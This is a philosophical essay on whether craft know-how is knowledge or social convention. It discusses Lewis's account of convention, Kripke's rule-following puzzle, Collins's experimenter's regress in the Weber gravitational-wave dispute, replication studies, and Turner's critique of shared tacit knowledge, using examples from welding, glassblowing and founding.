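People can test whether an ingredient matters by leaving it out only if they know it is there. No smith knew that his steel contained vanadium, so none could have deliberately tested steel without it, although a smith might have learned something by trying ingots from different merchants. This is also why Intel copied the pipes and paint of its plants as well as the manufacturing recipe.

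### Whether a recipe with idle steps is knowledge

A technician who has followed the three-hour protocol hundreds of times knows that it produces usable DNA. Her belief is true, she has plenty of evidence for it, and it would be true in other laboratories with the same materials. The two unnecessary steps don't make it false, because a protocol can work even if some of its steps aren't needed.

If she also believes that every step is necessary, her knowledge is mixed with error. If she has no opinion about the individual steps, her knowledge is partial but not mistaken. Two people can therefore follow the same recipe equally well but know different things about it. An anti-intellectualist can say that both are able to extract DNA, and that someone who knows which steps matter has the further ability to shorten or repair the procedure.

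Keeping a step can be sensible even when nobody knows whether it helps. Tapping a glassblower's pipe takes a second, but testing it properly might take hundreds of bulbs. A step that takes a third of the working day is more worth testing.

Not knowing why a technique works becomes a problem when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recalls Plato's example of a traveller who knows the road to Larissa, and argues that he is better off if he also knows why it is the right road. People who know why a technique works can adapt it when their old materials are no longer available. But the reason has to be right and reasonably complete, since the students who were given half of the explanation of how the wheel worked became worse at understanding the rest.

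## The argument that know-how is shared convention

A trade may keep useless steps in a recipe because each worker copies the others. Some sociologists of science have gone much further, claiming that agreement within a community settles what counts as doing a thing properly, who is skilled at it, and even what counts as knowledge. If they are right, a bronze founder's know-how may depend more on what other founders accept than on how bronze behaves.

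### What makes something a convention

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in a 1969 book. He began with situations in which people do well only if their choices fit together. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) illustrates this with two drivers who can each keep to the left or the right. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side, whichever side it is, and 0 otherwise.

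The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regular way of behaving in some recurring situation is a convention in a group if it meets the following conditions, and the members all know that it does, know that the others know, and so on:

- Everyone behaves in this way.
- Everyone expects the others to do so.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about how their actions should combine.
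- If all but one behave in this way, everyone prefers that the last person do so too.
- There is an incompatible way of behaving that everyone would want the last person to adopt if all the rest had adopted it.

Driving on the right in the United States meets all of these conditions. Breathing fails the last one, because people have no alternative that would work just as well.

Suppose two glassblowers cool their work in the same kiln every evening. Cooling schedules A and B both give sound glass, but if one sets the kiln for A and the other resets it for B, they spoil everything inside. They could also cool the glass quickly, which cracks it. In the table, each glassblower gets 1 for sound glass and 0 for spoiled glass.

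| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Second cools quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First cools quickly | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If two practitioners settle on option A, it is a convention, because each has a reason to use it as long as the other does, and option B would have served as well. But agreeing on quick cooling can't make it work.

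If the two glassblowers had separate kilns, they would not need to match each other. Both might still use A because the same person taught them, but that would be a shared habit, not a convention in Lewis's sense.

| Part of the recipe | Would another choice have worked as well? | Do people need to match? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving temperatures in Celsius | Yes | Yes, if they use the same instructions |
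| The direction of the thread on a bulb | Yes | Yes, bulb makers and socket makers do |
| Using schedule A instead of B | Yes | Only if they share a kiln |
| Tapping the pipe twice | Yes, if tapping does nothing | No |
| Cooling the glass slowly | No | No |

Only the first two are clearly conventions. But some philosophers think Lewis's definition is too narrow. Wayne Davis objects that fashions are conventions even though we don't usually care how other people dress. On a broader definition, tapping the pipe could be a convention if glassblowers do it to look like proper glassblowers, but slow cooling would still not be one.

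People may also follow a convention without realising they have a choice. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. He thought the language was still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and its speakers could have learned a different one with similar effort. A glassblower's certainty that there is only one way to do something is therefore weak evidence that no other way exists.

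Another criticism is that convention is a matter of degree. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a practice is by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". One such measure is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of a possible outcome. If half of all isolated glass trades would settle on schedule A and half on B, the entropy is 1 bit. If 99% would settle on A, it is about 0.08 bits, and if every trade would end up cooling its glass slowly, it is zero. So nearly every recipe may contain some convention, but some parts are far more conventional than others.

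### Agreement about what counts as the same

The sociologists' case begins with a puzzle about rules. In Fetz and Collins, Collins traces nearly all his ideas to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and to Peter Winch, who applied it to social science. He says the sociologists David Bloor and Barry Barnes came from the same background. When philosophers asked how people make truth, his generation answered "by social agreement".

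Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 but otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both operations. She can't show that she meant addition by remembering that she learned to count two heaps together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

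Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person alone makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". But other people accept her as someone who can add if her answers agree with theirs often enough. On this view, it makes sense to talk of following a rule correctly only where people agree in this way.

The same difficulty can arise in a foundry. A founder trains her apprentice on 20 small melts and tells him to carry on in the same way. With his first large crucible, he waits twice as long before pouring and insists that this is the same way, because he is allowing the same time for each kilogram. The 20 melts fit his rule as well as hers. If all the other founders side with her, he has misunderstood, and on Kripke's account there is nothing deeper than their agreement to appeal to. The American philosopher Stephen Turner even doubts that founders who agree must share any one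 thing that explains their agreement.

But although agreement among the founders may decide whether the apprentice is following the trade's rule, it can't make the rule work. They can test whether it works by pouring the metal. If his castings are sound and theirs are full of holes, he has failed to follow the rule and still judged the metal better than they did. A whole trade can also follow its rule correctly and fail, as the smiths who made Damascus steel may have done when their ore changed.

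Founders also have to agree on how to use the words "sound" and "hole", as a defender of the sociological view can answer, but it doesn't follow that they decide by agreement which castings have holes. Kripke himself warned against thinking that the right answer to a sum is, by definition, whatever most people would give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine similarly argued about logic that convention gives the sentence "Everything is identical to itself" its meaning, but that this is no reason to think convention also makes it true.

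### Knowledge as what a community accepts

In the 1970s Bloor and Barnes developed the strong programme at the University of Edinburgh. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, explains that the strong programme looks for social influences on all beliefs, whereas a "weak" programme would look for them only in false ones. Bloor's principle of symmetry requires the same types of cause to explain true and false beliefs. Under this principle, a historian who explains chemists' former belief in phlogiston by their training and interests can't explain their later belief in oxygen just by saying that oxygen exists.

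In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor proposed that sociologists treat as knowledge whatever people take to be knowledge. He reserved the word for what a group accepts collectively and counted what only an individual believes as mere belief. On this definition, know-how can rest on convention and still be knowledge.

Bloor did not think communities could accept whatever they liked. He objected to the phrase "mere convention" because conventional requirements can be very hard to meet. For example, a trade may agree to sell only bulbs without visible bubbles and then find such bulbs difficult to make. He and Barnes also accepted that people's experience of the material world helps cause their beliefs. Collins adopted a stricter version of symmetry. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes him as saying that sociologists must treat the natural world "as though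 it did not affect our perception of it".

Bloor's definition suits a historian who wants to explain why violinists trusted old Italian violins without first finding out whether the violinists were right. But it gives odd answers about what violinists knew. Under it, they would have known that old violins carry better in a hall for as long as they collectively accepted it, although listeners in blind tests judged that new ones carried better. A violinist who had privately discovered the mistake would have had only a belief until she persuaded the others. A customer who asks whether the founder knows that the bronze is ready wants to know about the bronze as well as the founder's reputation.

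### The experimenter's regress

Collins's argument about experiments is more of a threat, because it concerns skill at getting a physical result. His main example is the search for gravitational waves. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set vibrating very slightly. Other disturbances also make a bar vibrate, so he used two bars far apart and looked for vibrations in both at once. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, reports that Weber found waves about 1,000 times as often as calculations from Einstein's theory predicted, but six other experiments found none.

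It might seem that physicists only had to find out which detectors were good. Collins argues that this leads them in a circle:

1. To find out whether waves this strong reach the earth, physicists must build a good detector and see what it records.
2. To find out whether a new kind of detector is good, they must see whether it gives the right result.
3. The right result is to record waves if they are there, and nothing if they aren't.
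4. To know which of these is right, they must already know whether waves this strong reach the earth.

Physicists can't escape the circle because the skill is tacit. If they could check from a list that someone had done everything properly, they wouldn't need to look at the result. In *Paper 1*, a summary of his 1975 article, Collins says that there are no direct measures of whether someone has exercised a skill properly "except getting the right result". Weber could therefore say that his critics lacked the skill to detect the waves, and they could say that he had mistaken noise for a signal.

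Collins had meant to compare physicists whose detectors worked with those whose detectors didn't, as he had done with the TEA laser. While driving across Nevada at the end of a research trip around the United States, he realised that he couldn't tell which detectors worked. For about 20 minutes he thought he had ruined his PhD, until it occurred to him that the physicists couldn't tell either.

The dispute ended around 1975 for almost everyone except Weber and his supporters. Collins explains in *Paper 2* that a physicist who recorded nothing could have concluded either that there was nothing to record or that he lacked the skill. Richard Garwin was the first to reject Weber's results unequivocally in print, and others soon followed. Collins and Evans say in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that wide enough agreement settles all at once which theory is right, which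 experiments to rely on and which scientists have the skill. On this account, agreement came first, and Weber's lack of skill was part of what physicists agreed on.

### Calibration and its limits

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thinks that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim before they agreed to do so. The critics had calibrated their detectors by sending acoustic pulses of known energy into the bars, and they could detect these pulses. Weber could not, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also exchanged data and computer programs, and tried Weber's method on their own data to look for waves that their own method had missed, but found none.

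Weber had also made mistakes that anyone could check. He admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his bars. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart. A gravitational wave moves at the speed of light and crosses the earth in less than a twentieth of a second, so it could not have caused these coincidences. His procedure could evidently find coincidences in noise.

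In *Paper 3*, Collins replies that calibration need not have settled the dispute, because someone could question whether an artificial pulse affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this kind of test. Collins adds that he never called Weber's critics irrational or said replication was impossible.

He is right that Weber could have rejected the test. But to reject it convincingly, Weber needed to say how gravitational waves differed from the pulses, and physicists could test what he said. In 1970 Weber suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the metal, making the bars more sensitive than anyone had assumed. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by sending pulses too weak to detect into their bar for two months, and none became detectable. They also sent in groups of five equal pulses strong enough to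 detect. If the pulses had been releasing stored energy, the first in each group should have used some of it up and got a bigger boost than the last, but there was no significant difference.

Franklin's history also partly supports Collins. Critics had accused Weber of choosing the detection threshold that gave him the best result. In 1976 he published evidence that his signal persisted when he changed the threshold, and Franklin found that nobody tried to answer it. Weber's 1970 article had received 149 citations, but the 1976 one received only 14, three of them from Weber himself. By then physicists had evidently decided that he was not worth answering. That was a judgement about his competence, as Collins says, but they had reached it partly by finding errors in his work.

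Franklin also considers the case unusual, because physicists can normally calibrate an instrument with something they already understand. To test a new spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, they can check that it shows the known lines of hydrogen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) explains. A critic could still ask how they know the lines are right, and then question that answer too.

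Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that Collins had restated an ancient debate about scepticism, and that the mitigated sceptics had already offered a way out. Broadly, mitigated sceptics accept that we can't have certainty but think we can still have better reasons for one belief than for another. A furnace gauge raises the same problem. We can check it only with another instrument, which we would also have to check, but nobody concludes that founders decide the temperature of a furnace by agreement.

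### Lasers, detectors and the Mozart effect

The regress is much less of a problem when anyone can see whether a process has worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins's own comment that "the circle was readily broken" in the case of the TEA laser, because everyone accepted the ability to vaporise concrete as a sign of quality. Physicists had to agree that a working laser should do this, but they could then check by firing it at concrete.

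Laser builders could say in advance what their device should do, because they were trying to make something. Weber was trying to measure something, and nobody could say in advance what a good detector should record without assuming an answer to the question it was meant to settle. Most process know-how is about making things. A founder, for example, can judge a casting by cutting it open, without first deciding who is a good founder.

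Collins no longer uses the regress to argue that scientists construct the physical world. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he says that his group wanted to show science as "a craft embedded in society" and never campaigned against science. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he explains that by 1981 he had concluded that nobody could prove the world to be a social construct. Nature might determine scientists' long-term conclusions, but in the short term they can keep arguing about what the data mean. He now treats relativism as a rule of method, under which sociologists should explain why scientists believe something without appealing to its truth, because that answer would end the inquiry too soon.

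He applied the rule to the detection of gravitational waves in September 2015. Within a few days he had decided that it was the "real thing", but as a sociologist he asks why nobody in mainstream physics doubts it. He also says that physicists can now judge the competence of such experiments by their outcomes, as laser builders could. The rule is a reasonable way to do research, but it can't support the view that know-how is only convention, because a sociologist who leaves the metal out of every explanation of what founders believe will produce explanations that include only founders.

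People sometimes disagree about who has succeeded because they haven't settled what they are trying to produce. Potters describes the philosopher Uljana Feest's study of the Mozart effect in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation*. In the original experiments, people did better on three spatial tasks from an intelligence test after hearing a Mozart sonata for two pianos than after relaxing music or silence. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect with different tests, and some suggested that any upbeat music would work by putting people in a good mood. The original team replied that it had claimed an improvement in only one kind of spatial ability.

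Feest argues that Franklin's strategies could not have settled this dispute, because the psychologists did not know exactly what their tests of spatial reasoning measured. Any further check would have relied on a test that somebody could dispute. She agrees with Collins that unstated skills and assumptions affected the psychologists' judgements, but she thinks the psychologists made progress by stating these assumptions and testing them. Most concluded that Mozart's music does not improve spatial reasoning in general.

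Suppose potters in a workshop disagree about who can make a "lively" glaze, and some of them mean shine while others mean depth of colour. Until they separate the two meanings, they may take each other for bad potters. Once they do, they can find out which firing schedule produces each effect.

### Blaming a failure on missing skill

Feest argues in *Why Replication Is Overrated* that every replication involves judgements about what counts as the same. So when a replication fails, the original researchers can say that the replicators did a different experiment because they lacked the necessary skill.

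This may be true. Mindwise's *A flair for science* quotes the psychologist Jacob Jolij, who stimulates people's brains with a magnetic coil and says that positioning the coil and handling the subjects take a lot of tacit knowledge. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) reports biologist Mina Bissell's warning that the drive to replicate experiments could unfairly discredit work that depends on such techniques. But researchers could use the same defence to protect any result, including Weber's. To judge whether the defence holds in a particular case, someone has to find the missing skill or at least test the most likely candidates.

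*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines, Su and colleagues, 2014) describes how Bissell's own laboratory in Berkeley and a group in Boston kept getting different results when they analysed cells from human breast tissue. Both labelled the cells with fluorescent antibodies and used a machine to measure how brightly each one glowed. They looked for the cause of the discrepancy for more than a year, and found it only when scientists from both laboratories worked side by side on the same tissue. To break the tissue up, one laboratory stirred it vigorously, while the other rocked it gently for much longer. When they treated the tissue the same way, their results agreed.

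Each laboratory had a local habit that it hadn't thought worth mentioning, as Collins would expect. The laboratories needed to use the same method to compare their results, and if either method would have served, their choice between them was a convention by Lewis's definition. But they could not decide by agreement what vigorous stirring does to breast cells. They had agreed on their aim for over a year without getting the same result. As with the recovery of Fogbank, they had to find the physical difference before they could succeed.

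*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether expert advice could make failed psychology replications succeed. Ebersole and colleagues chose ten studies from an earlier replication project. The original researchers had raised concerns about the design of each replication before it began, and only one of the ten replications had then produced a statistically significant effect. Ebersole and colleagues revised the ten protocols and put them through expert review. Several laboratories then ran both the earlier and the revised protocol for each study. The median total sample was about 1,280 people per study, large enough to detect quite small effects.

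| Version of the study | Median effect (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 |
| Earlier replication | 0.11 |
| New replication with the earlier protocol | 0.04 |
| New replication with the revised protocol | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a result, and one of 0.05 for about 0.25%. The revised protocols therefore did little to restore the effects. When Ebersole and colleagues combined all the evidence, including the original studies, the effects were on average 78% smaller than first reported.

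A defender of the original studies could reply that reviewers can pass on only what they can put into words. The Boston and Berkeley biologists failed to solve their problem at a distance and succeeded only by working together. *Many Labs 5* doesn't rule this out. But many of the psychological studies involved tasks such as reading a text and answering questions, which leave less room for manual skill than breaking up tissue. The original researchers could test the reply by rerunning their experiments while someone else assigned the participants to groups and scored the results. If they have a skill that they can't describe, they should still get the effect.

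Trying to replicate an experiment can also help people put their skills into words. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) studied psychologists who replicate experiments. They describe how this work makes the psychologists reflect on what counts as the same experiment and on the role of judgement and feeling. A researcher who follows her usual method with her usual colleagues seldom has to ask these questions.

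### The standard and what meets it

Agreement does play a large part in deciding who counts as skilled, because people agree on what a good product is. Suppose a glassblower makes 100 bulbs, of which 80 have no bubble wider than 1 millimetre and 95 have none wider than 2 millimetres. If the trade raises its limit on bubble width from 1 millimetre to 2, the number of bulbs that pass rises from 80 to 95. The glassblower may then be considered good instead of mediocre, without doing anything differently.

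But the change doesn't affect what she can do. Under both standards, she makes 80 bulbs in 100 without a bubble wider than 1 millimetre. Her know-how relates a procedure and its conditions to a standard. Blowing glass in this way, from a melt like this one, gives bulbs that meet this standard about 80% of the time. If the trade chooses a different standard, the claim about the old one will still be true. To get 95 bulbs in 100 past the old limit, someone would have to change the glass or the way she works it, perhaps by leaving the melt in the furnace longer so that more bubbles escape.

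The relation still holds when the standard is a matter of taste. If potters call a glaze good only when a certain group of judges likes it, the standard depends entirely on people, and a change of fashion could reverse it. But a potter can't make the judges like her glaze by deciding that they do. She has to know what they like, which is a fact about people, and how to produce it, which depends on clay, minerals and heat.

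## Whether practitioners share any one body of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Stephen Turner rejects two accounts of what practitioners of a trade share. The first is Collins's, in which collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, roughly as potters who all make good glazes may seem to share one body of know-how that masters hand down to apprentices. The second, held by many who call know-how a convention, is that a trade has a single set of unwritten rules.

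### Turner's argument

Turner (1994), in *The Social Theory of Practices*, examined a large family of terms, including "tradition", "paradigm" and "tacit knowledge", that scholars use for what the members of a group supposedly have in common. He had first hoped to add to the theory of tradition, but ended up arguing that we should give up the idea in its usual forms. He asked whether there really are things that people share or inherit, or whether these are "merely figures of speech". His argument runs roughly as follows:

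1. If practitioners share a piece of tacit knowledge, the same thing is in each of their heads.
2. They were not born with it, so something must have passed it on to each of them.
3. Learners receive only what is public, such as performances to watch and corrections to hear.
4. Learners can respond to the same performances and corrections by forming different habits that produce the same behaviour.
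5. Therefore, even when practitioners behave alike, nothing tacit need be the same in each head.

The first premise uses "share" in its literal sense. Two people can share a taxi because there is only one taxi. A habit is in a person's brain and body, so two people can't share one in this way. Each of them must have their own habit of the same kind.

Two apprentice welders illustrate the fourth premise. To make a good joint, they have to hold the tip of the welding rod at the right distance from the steel. Their teacher shows them how, and says "too far" or "too close" when they get it wrong. Ann learns to listen for a steady crackle, while Ben learns to watch the width of the pool of molten metal. Neither mentions their cue to anyone, and the teacher may rely on a different one. The table shows how many good welds each might make out of 100.

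| | Ordinary conditions | Noisy workshop | Scratched visor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who listens | 95 | 60 | 95 |
| Ben, who watches | 95 | 95 | 60 |

In ordinary conditions, nobody could tell from their welds that Ann and Ben had learned different things. As Turner put it in *Practice Then and Now*, training produces only "external similarities of performance".

The discovery of mirror neurons, which fire both when we make a movement and when we see someone else make it, challenged the third premise because these neurons might seem to copy a skill directly from one person to another. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, Turner (2014) answers that they respond to movements anyone can see, and that nothing checks whether the copies are the same. Dancers and non-dancers who watch the same movement mirror different things. Millions of people have watched Tiger Woods swing a golf club, but none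 has copied the swing exactly.

Turner also rejects a common argument for shared tacit knowledge, that people could not communicate or do science together without the same unstated framework. The argument shows at most that each person needs some tacit knowledge, not that everyone needs the same tacit knowledge. Polanyi's regress doesn't establish shared knowledge either, because two readers of a furnace manual could use different skills to follow it.

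### How much the argument rules out

The argument shows only that practitioners need not have the same habits. Turner goes further, saying that getting the same practice into many heads would take a process "little short of magical". But his standard is very high, since he thinks people really share something only if it is passed on without error. Gulick, in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, objects that Turner seems to have borrowed this demand for sameness from the laws of physics. Two keys can differ by a hundredth of a millimetre and open the same lock, and we would ordinarily say that they have the same shape. If being alike in the ways that matter is enough, ordinary training might often give people the same practice.

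People can test whether it does succeed. If Ann and Ben make mistakes under different conditions, they are probably using different cues. If they make the same mistakes, they may well be using the same cue, as the instructed novices and the professional chick sexers apparently were.

Turner thinks that learning from experience makes people differ even more than training does, because nobody controls the feedback. That seems doubtful for process know-how. Every welder gets the same feedback from the steel, and that feedback eliminates habits that leave the rod too far from the metal. Competent welders will tend to converge on a cue if it is the only reliable one, but they can go on using different cues if several are reliable.

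The argument is compatible with individual know-how. Ann's habit works whether or not Ben has it too, and Turner accepts that people acquire a great deal that they can't put into words. But he rejects the idea of a collective tacit object that exists apart from individuals and explains what they do. His argument therefore counts equally against the claims that welders succeed because they all have the trade's hidden knowledge and that they agree because they all have its hidden rules. It is a weaker objection to convention in Lewis's sense, which doesn't require the same habits behind the behaviour.

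Turner has since paid more attention to objects. After Europeans brought horses to the Americas, Native Americans became skilled riders, though they may have learned little or nothing from European riding traditions. But they had to learn to stay on the same animal as the Europeans did. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), he says that people form their own habits around public things, such as rituals, tools and standard screws, and don't have "cookie cutter brains" that have all downloaded the same programme. He adds that much of our ancestors' knowledge is built into the objects we use, so we no longer have it ourselves. The clip that held the door seal in place at the car plant is a small example.

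### Standards and mutual correction

Gulick mainly objects that Turner makes habits "carry the full burden of explanation". He thinks a practice also involves a purpose and a commitment to a community's standards of excellence. A habit of listening for a crackle does not explain why Ann grinds out a weld that would have held but looks uneven. To explain that, we have to mention what welders regard as good work.

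This is a fair criticism of any account that mentions only habits, but a standard can be public in a way that a habit is not. Welders can point to a sample joint, pass round a gauge, or read the limits in a building code. Gulick himself says that much of what is central to a practice is explicit. If so, Ann and Ben can work to the same standard without having the same tacit knowledge of how to meet it. Turner's argument also applies to standards that are harder to state, such as what counts as a "lively" glaze. Two potters may approve of the same pots for different reasons, and this may not show until they disagree about a new pot.

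Joseph Rouse, an American philosopher of science, accepts much of Turner's criticism but thinks the idea of a practice survives it. In *An Interview with Joseph Rouse* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Rouse, 2025), he calls Turner "spot on" about two conceptions of a practice, as a regularity in what people do and as a set of shared presuppositions. He thinks Turner was wrong to assume that there were no others.

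Rouse (2007), in *Practice Theory*, argues that there is a further reason why regularities can't define a practice. As in Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus", past behaviour alone can't settle which regularity is the practice. He proposes that practitioners share a practice because they can hold one another to account. A performance is part of a practice if it is appropriate to treat it as a correct or incorrect performance of that practice. When one practitioner corrects another, the correction can also be right or wrong, and others can correct it in turn. Suppose a foreman rejects Ben's weld and Ben replies that the foreman used the wrong gauge. They may judge welds by different cues, but they share a practice because each has to answer the other's criticism.

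This account explains quite well how Ann and Ben can belong to one trade. Turner (2007), in *Explaining Normativity*, replies that it avoids the problem of transmission only by becoming "uninformative". It establishes that practitioners treat some performances as correct, but it doesn't explain how any of them came to perform correctly, and we still need to know what each of them learned to explain that.

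Mutual correction also doesn't guarantee that anyone is right. Violinists could correct a student for doubting that old Italian violins carry best, even though the blind tests haven't supported that belief. Rouse counts materials and instruments as part of a practice, so he can agree that whether a weld is good depends on the steel as well as on other welders' judgment. But then the steel explains why the joint holds, and the welders' correction of one another does not.

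### Learning a community's language

Collins defends collective tacit knowledge more directly. Taber (2013) reviews Collins's 2010 book in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* and reports that Collins thinks this knowledge is "located in society" and that individuals draw on it like parasites. Collins compares the people in a society to the connected neurones in a brain. Taber doubts that such knowledge must stay tacit, because if people can detect the cues that guide their behaviour, someone could in principle write those cues down.

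The comparison with neurones suggests an answer to Turner. A memory may depend on many neurones without each one containing a copy of it. Similarly, a community might know something because its members know different parts of it and talk to one another, even if they don't all know the same thing. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, but it also gives us no reason to think the community contains anything beyond its members, their habits, their conversations and the things they use.

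Collins's best example is language. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a group develops its way of talking through its practical work, but that an individual can learn to talk that way without doing the work. They call this ability interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They think an individual's fluency depends on something collective because it fades without contact with the group.

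They also propose the bold hypothesis that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. In their test, a questioner tries to tell a sociologist from a physicist by their answers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares this to a Turing test, in which the questioner tries to tell a machine from a person.

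Collins was a suitable subject because he had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s had spent more time with them than with any other group. Collins (2016) describes the first test in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. One physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one. Seven could not tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

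In 2015 he took a longer test, partly to see how much he had forgotten. One of the eight questions asked whether physicists could separate the signals of two identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. Nine people answered all the questions, and the markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists |
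|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins did almost as well as the specialists, and much better than astronomers and astrophysicists in the specialists' department. Two further social scientists with no special knowledge of the subject, whose marks are in the last column, could hardly tell the groups apart. One later marker, a physicist from another field, gave the specialists 25 and Collins only 19. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that the marker was responding to style.

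### What talk can teach

The tests were small, and their rules favoured someone who had learned by talking. The organisers of the first test banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins could not do a calculation or help build a detector, and no question required him to. He had also visited laboratories and read papers, so the tests can't show that he learned everything from conversation.

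Still, Collins had learned more than a stock of phrases. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise nearly enough, and that the extra length would make up the shortfall. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the larger detectors would need. It had not, and Barish conceded that adding it might introduce new noise, but he thought this would be a routine engineering problem. Collins was building on the objections of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, but he had to see which question to ask next.

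A test with blind people gives better evidence about what people can learn from talk, because someone blind from a very early age can't have learned much about seeing by doing it. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins attributes this to blind people living among sighted people and constantly hearing them talk, whereas most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk about their lives. He and Evans have since accepted that their hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

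Collins and Evans say that even if the hypothesis is true, conversation teaches only an understanding of a practice, not the practice itself. A foundry manager who has talked with founders for ten years might explain convincingly when to pour and notice a mistake in someone else's explanation, but be unable to judge a melt. A customer who knows nothing about bronze probably couldn't tell the manager from a founder by listening to them, just as the social scientists couldn't pick out the physicists, and would do better to ask each of them to pour a casting.

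The results don't show that Collins and the physicists had the same tacit knowledge, either. They gave similar answers after learning in very different ways. A physicist might have worked out from an equation what Collins remembered from a conversation over lunch. Turner's argument would lead us to expect this, because the judges compared only public performances.

The way Collins's knowledge faded is better evidence for a collective element. He marked some of the physicists' answers wrong because he thought detectors should go underground mainly to escape the gravitational pull of moving air. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground were a more serious problem. He could have learned this from a published paper, but he found it harder to replace his knowledge of whom to take seriously. When he looked through 104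 emails about the first detection of gravitational waves, he knew only 20 of the 45 writers, even roughly. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. This knowledge depends on the community because it is about the community's members, but each physicist could still have different impressions of them.

### Many habits fitted to one material

If Turner is right, a trade's know-how may consist of many individual habits that are alike mainly in what they achieve. Ann and Ben would both know how to weld without knowing the same thing. Intellectualists can accept this, because on Stanley and Williamson's account a person needs to know only some way to do the task. Ann knows that going by the sound is a way for her to weld, and Ben knows that going by the look of the weld pool is a way for him to weld.

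If welders share no hidden rule, something else must explain why such different habits produce such similar welds. The simplest explanation is that welders have all adjusted their habits to the same steel, which melts and joins in the same way for everyone. Turner's argument therefore fits well with the view that know-how is about the world, even though it might seem to leave know-how without a common subject. If he is right, agreement between practitioners is also more informative. If Ann and Ben both say that a rod is too far from the steel, their agreement is better evidence when they rely on different cues than when they rely on the same ones.

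However, people with different habits can also agree because they had the same teacher. If the teacher is wrong about the distance, his corrections may lead Ann and Ben to the same wrong distance by different cues. Violinists might likewise agree because they learned to please the same teachers. To find out whether the welders have adjusted to the steel or only to their teacher, someone has to bend the welded joints until they break.

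A workshop's record of its know-how also depends on which practitioners it asks. If an engineer interviews only Ann and writes "listen for a steady crackle", the instruction will be true but will leave out Ben's method. The engineer should watch several welders, preferably in bad conditions, when their differences show. Otherwise, when Ben retires, the workshop will still have someone who can make the weld, but perhaps nobody who can make it reliably in a noisy room.
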